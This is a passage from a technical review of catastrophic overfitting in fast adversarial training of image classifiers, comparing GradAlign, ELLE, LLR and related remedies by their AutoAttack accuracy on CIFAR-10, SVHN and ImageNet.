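λ · [1 − cos(∇ℓ(x), ∇ℓ(x + η))]

GradAlign compares the image with one random point, so it doesn't need the inner search that LLR uses. But like CURE, it differentiates through input gradients, which makes training about three times slower than with the fast gradient sign method alone.

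At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, the ResNet-18 trained with GradAlign reached 44.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 42.80% for the random start. At 16/255, where every other one-step method in the comparison had collapsed, it reached 20.56%. GradAlign also prevented the collapse at 24/255 and 32/255, but the result at 32/255 has little practical value because clean accuracy was only 23%.

On ImageNet, plain one-step training didn't collapse at 2/255, 4/255 or 6/255, and GradAlign brought no clear benefit. One-step training with a random start, which was meant to prevent collapse, collapsed at 6/255.

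The penalty needs careful tuning. Andriushchenko and Flammarion raised λ from 0.2 at 8/255 to 2 at 16/255 on CIFAR-10, and used 2.5 at 8/255 on SVHN. *SORA* (2026), which proposes a newer fast training method, fixed λ at 0.2 for all datasets in its comparison. This may have put GradAlign at a disadvantage on some of them.

Abad Rocamora, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Local Linearity Regularization to Overcome Catastrophic Overfitting*, found further weaknesses in GradAlign. With a different 200-pass schedule and the default λ, it collapsed at several perturbation sizes, including 8/255. At 26/255 they tried seven values of λ, and six led either to collapse or to a network that gives every image the same label. The loss of a constant network is perfectly linear, but the measured misalignment still rose to 1 because the cosine between two vanishing gradients is essentially noise.

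### ELLE: linearity from three points

Abad Rocamora and colleagues' own penalty, ELLE, needs no input gradients. It draws two random points a and b within the perturbation limit and a random mixing weight α between 0 and 1, and compares the loss at the mixed point with the mixed losses:

E = |ℓ((1 − α)a + αb) − (1 − α)ℓ(a) − αℓ(b)|²

If the loss is linear, E is zero. For a smooth loss, the quantity inside the bars is approximately

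−(α(1 − α)/2) · (a − b)ᵀH(a − b)

so ELLE penalizes the squared curvature between random pairs of points. It requires three extra forward passes and more memory, but no differentiation through gradients. A CIFAR-10 training run took 6.29 minutes, compared with 15.89 for GradAlign and 5.06 for one-step training without a penalty.

An adaptive version, ELLE-A, adjusts the weight λ as needed. The weight starts at zero, jumps to its maximum whenever E exceeds its past average by two standard deviations, and then decays until the next jump.

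With λ large enough, neither version collapsed on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 at any tested size up to 26/255, or on SVHN up to 12/255. ELLE also survived 1,000 passes through CIFAR-10 at 18/255, 22/255 and 26/255. With λ too small, the collapse returned. These are the AutoAttack accuracies after 30 passes on CIFAR-10:

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 26/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradAlign | 44.66% | 17.46% | 10.00% |
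| ELLE | 42.78% | 18.28% | 11.71% |
| ELLE-A | 44.32% | 18.03% | 12.25% |
| N-FGSM | 44.81% | 20.59% | 10.96% |
| N-FGSM with ELLE-A | 45.05% | 20.48% | 12.03% |
| Adversarial training, 10 PGD steps | 46.95% | 24.77% | 14.42% |

ELLE's main benefit is reliability. N-FGSM, which has no linearity penalty, was as good or better at 8/255 and 16/255 in these short runs. But in 200-pass runs on a Wide ResNet-28-10 at 26/255, N-FGSM's accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack fell to zero, while ELLE's was 14.25%. Preventing a collapse at that size is worth little, though, because none of the 26/255 results is far above the 10% that guessing would give.

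The same team also tested a version of LLR that needs less compute because it replaces the inner search with a random perturbation. This version, which adds one-step adversarial training, reached 42.18% at 8/255. The original 52.81% came from a much larger network and a 15-step search, so the two results don't conflict.

*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (2022) derives another penalty from the linear approximation error and combines it with a scaled step size. In *Fast Adversarial Training with Noise Augmentation* (2022), Niu, Zhang and colleagues simplified GradAlign by aligning logits instead of gradients, which halved the training time and improved the results. They then removed the alignment too, and the added noise alone still prevented the collapse.

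### Is nonlinearity the cause?

If noise alone can prevent the collapse, an explicit linearity penalty isn't necessary. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) goes further and concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be sufficient to prevent the collapse but is not necessary.

The best evidence for a deeper cause comes from experiments that changed the training data. In *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features*, Ortiz-Jimenez, de Jorge and colleagues (2022) added to each CIFAR-10 image a faint pattern specific to its class, which changed each pixel value by β. They then trained with the fast gradient sign method at 4/255 and 6/255, perturbation sizes at which training on the original data does not collapse.

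When β was much smaller than ε, the network did not use the patterns and training went normally. When β was much larger, the patterns alone were enough to classify the images robustly. But when β was close to ε, training collapsed. At that strength, the patterns identify the class perfectly on clean images but aren't enough under attack, so a robust network must combine them with the original image content.

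Loss curvature rose steeply at first under both one-step and PGD training. PGD training then limited it, but under one-step training it jumped to about 100 times the PGD level. After the collapse, the network relied only on the patterns, as a network with ordinary training does.

In a control experiment, Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues removed the part of each image that overlapped with the patterns, so that the network no longer had to combine the two. The curvature stayed low and no setting of β and ε caused a collapse. They conclude that combining the features makes the loss more nonlinear, that the nonlinearity breaks the one-step attack, and that the network can then fall back on the easy features.

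On this account, nonlinearity has a deeper cause, but it is what makes the training attack fail, which explains why penalizing it works. It is less certain how far the account extends to natural images. The curvature follows the same two phases on unmodified CIFAR-10, and removing high-frequency detail from the images raised robust accuracy after one-step training at 8/255 from zero to 47.0%. At 16/255, the same filter didn't help.

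Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, examined the collapse in much finer steps. The cosine between the directions of the training attack and PGD fell from 0.79 to 0.32 over 200 to 300 batches before robustness collapsed, which fits the view that the attack fails first. Pan also compared the collapsed weights with a running average of the weights, which had stayed robust. Along the straight line between them, the training loss varied by at most 7.5%, while accuracy under PGD fell by a relative 69% to 77%. The training loss therefore does almost nothing to push the weights back to the robust ones.

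Pan's remedy resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under PGD drops too far. Training with it reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and none of the four runs collapsed. The reset does not fix plain one-step training, because the running average eventually drifts too. It works when added to a method that penalizes differences between the logits of clean and perturbed images, so it still relies partly on smoothness.

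Two other recent explanations concern what the network learns. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that a collapsed network has lost almost all the features that several classes share. This is consistent with the network falling back on easy features, but the features were measured after the collapse, so the finding can't show that losing them caused it. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, interpret the collapse as a weak backdoor, in which the perturbations act as triggers that distinguish the classes. They repair collapsed networks with backdoor defenses, such as fine-tuning or reinitializing some of the weights.

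### Robust, or only easier to attack

A model with a linear loss can still have many adversarial examples, and they are easy to find. The two-pixel classifier's loss gradient always points the same way, so its gradient alignment is exactly 1 at every scale of the logits. The GradAlign penalty would therefore be zero, however close the boundary was to the image.

Experiments support the view that GradAlign and ELLE mainly keep the training attack effective, and that most of the robustness comes from the attack. GradAlign without one-step adversarial training brought no significant gain in robustness. On SVHN at 12/255, ELLE had 5.07% accuracy under PGD when trained without attacks and 32.17% when trained with them.

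LLR is different, because penalizing γ alone, with μ = 0 and no adversarial training, gave 49.38% on the Wide ResNet-28-8, only 1.75 points less than the full objective. Qin and colleagues explain this with a bound for the usual loss:

|δ·∇ℓ(x)| ≤ √((2/q) · (γ + e))

Here q is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation of the loss. A perturbation that changes the logits a lot also tends to make the loss depart from its linear approximation, so a small γ forces the slope to be small too if e is small. LLR searches for the worst perturbation, while ELLE uses random ones, which barely change the logits of a high-dimensional image. This probably explains why ELLE needs attacks and LLR doesn't. Because a small γ also limits the slope, LLR's success, like CURE's, can't be credited to linearity alone. The explicit slope term mattered more on ImageNet, where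 leaving it out lowered accuracy under attack from 47.0% to 41.3%.

Similar accuracy under different attacks does not prove robustness either. The LLR network trained with one inner step had hardly any robustness, yet its accuracy was similar under the untargeted attack (1.8%) and the strongest one (1.6%).

The opposite error is more dangerous, because a collapsed network can look robust to a weak attack. In Pan's experiment, accuracy under three small PGD steps rose to 86%, while ten steps broke the model. When Ortiz-Jimenez and colleagues induced a collapse on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, even their strong version of PGD failed to find adversarial examples. Only AutoAttack showed that the networks were not robust.
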